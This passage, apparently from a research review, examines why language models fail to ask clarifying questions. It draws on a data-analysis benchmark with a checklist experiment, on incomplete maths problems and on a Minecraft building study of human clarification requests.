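The model received an answer to each question and followed them all. But the table also contained summary rows, which had large numbers of test takers and no school name. The reference program removed rows without a name and returned Dougherty Valley High. The model's program kept those rows but was otherwise the same in every important respect, and it returned an empty value.

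None of the model's four questions was foolish, and someone rating them one at a time could reasonably approve them all.

It is less clear that the model should have asked the user about the filter. Nobody who asks for a school wants a nameless summary row, so the request isn't ambiguous here. A competent analyst would notice that the result was empty and correct the program. The withdrawals example is different because the data can't show whether the user cares about the number of withdrawals or the amount. Hu and colleagues count both as questions that the model should have raised, although their procedure allows questions that the data can answer as well as questions about the user's wishes.

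### How much the questions covered

On the tasks they failed, the four models had 84% precision and 75% recall, so most of their questions were still relevant. The GPT models in HiL-Bench showed a more extreme version of this pattern, with much lower recall.

Recall was 53% for decisions that the request, the column descriptions and the background notes gave no clue about, and 80% for the others. This gap is unsurprising, because a model has little reason to ask about something its input doesn't mention.

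But only about one in six decisions had no clue in the input, so these account for only about a third of the misses. For the other misses, the input gave at least some support for the right choice. Of the missed decisions behind the failures, 7% to 13% were stated outright, depending on the model. A model that misses one of those needs to read the request more carefully, since asking the user to repeat it would only annoy them.

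The form of the questions may help explain the misses. In 69% to 78% of them, the model proposed a rule and asked the user to confirm or correct it. A model can ask the user to confirm only the assumptions it has identified, so it won't check what "most withdrawals" means if it hasn't detected that the phrase could refer to money.

Ordinary recall treats a decision that ruined the result the same as one that happened not to matter. Hu and colleagues count a decision if changing it would alter the output on at least one possible dataset with the same structure. By that definition, the handling of ties counts even when the actual data has no ties. An evaluator could also change each decision in the reference program, run the program on the actual data and mark the decisions that change the result. Recall over the marked decisions would measure the share of them that the model asks about. In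 the withdrawals example, that share would be 0%, compared with an ordinary recall of 67%.

This measure would be too narrow for a program that someone plans to reuse, since next month's data may contain ties. HiL-Bench doesn't need it, because it includes a blocker only if a wrong guess would ruin the result.

### The gain from a checklist

If models overlook decisions because nothing prompts them to think of them, a reminder should help. Hu and colleagues gave three models a checklist with five headings:

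- which tables, columns and values the request refers to;
- which rules decide what to include and how to define a measure;
- how to combine, count and calculate;
- what the result should contain, including its order and length;
- what to do in boundary cases such as missing values or no matches.

They compared this with a free-form instruction to list open decisions. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

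| Model | No questions | Free-form questions | Questions with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.9% | 48.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.9% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.1% | 65.2% | 75.0% |

The free-form instruction added 3 to 10 points, and the checklist added another 10 to 18. The models could evidently ask about many of these decisions once prompted to consider them, which supports the researchers' view that models have more trouble noticing open decisions than asking about them.

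But the checklist had an advantage on this benchmark, because the researchers derived its headings from mistakes that three models made on the same 1,534 tasks. One of those models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is also in the table. The headings are broad enough to be useful elsewhere, but the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller. The comparison also doesn't control for the number of questions. If the checklist made the models ask more, some of the gain may be due to the extra answers, which came from a model that could read the solution. A person who has to answer a question under every heading may also lose patience before the program is correct.

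### How reliable are the labels?

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled which decisions the questions covered and where each failure began. To check it, two people examined 120 failures without seeing its labels. They agreed on where each failure began, and their answer matched the model's in 101 cases (84%). They attributed 57% of the failures to a question that was never asked, compared with 60% for the model.

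In most disagreements, the people thought the tested model had raised the decisive point but received an inadequate answer. On another sample of 120, the people put recall at 77% and the labeling model put it at 74%. So the automatic labels seem to slightly overcount failures caused by missing questions, but not by enough to change the main finding. The differences between tested models are less certain, because the check included only 30 failures from each.

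The people and the model both used the reference program as the standard, so their agreement doesn't show that a real user would have cared about every choice in it. The study also includes only one run of each model on one benchmark.

### Incomplete maths problems

Some evidence suggests that models ask well-aimed questions when they ask at all. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) took well-defined maths problems and removed either one necessary fact or the question itself. One problem asks for the length of a hallway and gives the time a robot takes to travel a kilometre (2.5 hours), but omits how long the robot takes to go down the hallway. A problem with its question removed might state only that a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute.

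The researchers gave 1,311 such problems to five reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7. When the models did ask, a judge found that their questions addressed the gap 86% to 95% of the time for missing facts and 90% to 100% of the time for missing goals, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

However, the models often didn't ask. Given only the problem, they asked for information in an average of 26% of cases with a missing fact and 16% with a missing goal. When told they could ask, they did so in an average of about 50% of each type of case. For the two models whose reasoning was available, the researchers also looked at cases where the model answered despite a missing fact. In about a fifth of these, the need to ask appeared in the model's reasoning. The researchers conclude that the failure to ask is due more to a lack of inclination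 than to an inability to detect what is missing.

This conclusion is hard to extend to ordinary requests because each of these problems has a single gap, so any question about a relevant gap is about the decisive one. Problems with a missing goal are easier still, since "What would you like me to find?" is enough for any of them. In Hu and colleagues' failed tasks, by contrast, the reference programs averaged 2.7 decisions each, so a model could ask correctly about one and still miss another.

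The accuracy figures also exclude every problem on which the model asked nothing. If models tend to ask when the missing information is obvious, their questions will look more accurate than if they had to ask every time. The judge was DeepSeek R1, which also wrote the incomplete problems and was one of the five models tested. Three PhD students checked a sample of the problems, but the paper reports no human check of the verdicts on the questions. Judging the questions is fairly simple when the missing information is known, so the figures are probably close to correct, but they apply to a much easier task than finding the decisive point in a vague request.

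### What people ask about

People don't reliably ask about whatever is ambiguous, which makes models' failures harder to judge. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) found this in 100 conversations from a building task in Minecraft. One person, the architect, can see the structure to build and gives instructions to the builder, who places the blocks.

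The conversations contained 182 clarification questions and 218 requests for confirmation, such as "like that?". Experts had also marked 40 expressions as ambiguous, such as "that" or "the red end", because they could refer to more than one thing. Only one of these expressions was even close to the subject of a later clarification question. People instead asked about details of the task that the architect had left out, such as the color or orientation of the blocks.

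Most of the linguistically ambiguous expressions didn't need clarifying, because the ambiguity didn't affect the task. For example, if the architect says "that's perfect", it makes no difference whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower.

Sometimes the ambiguity did matter. One architect told the builder to place blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. Given the same conversation, a language model asked which of two things the architect meant.

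The models asked about ambiguous references to objects in the game somewhat more often than people did. Across 16 such references, Llama 3.3 70B asked a question aimed at the ambiguity five times; with other models and prompts, there were at most three such questions, and the human builders asked none. These counts are small, and one person did all the coding. The models were also told to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, whereas the builders were just playing the game. Madge and colleagues didn't measure whether the models' questions would have improved the building.

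Evaluators who use questions written by people as the standard should consider what task those people were doing. In Minecraft, a misplaced block takes seconds to remove, so a builder can reasonably guess and ask "like that?" afterwards. A coding agent that works for an hour before showing its result can't correct a wrong guess as quickly, so it has more reason to ask first.
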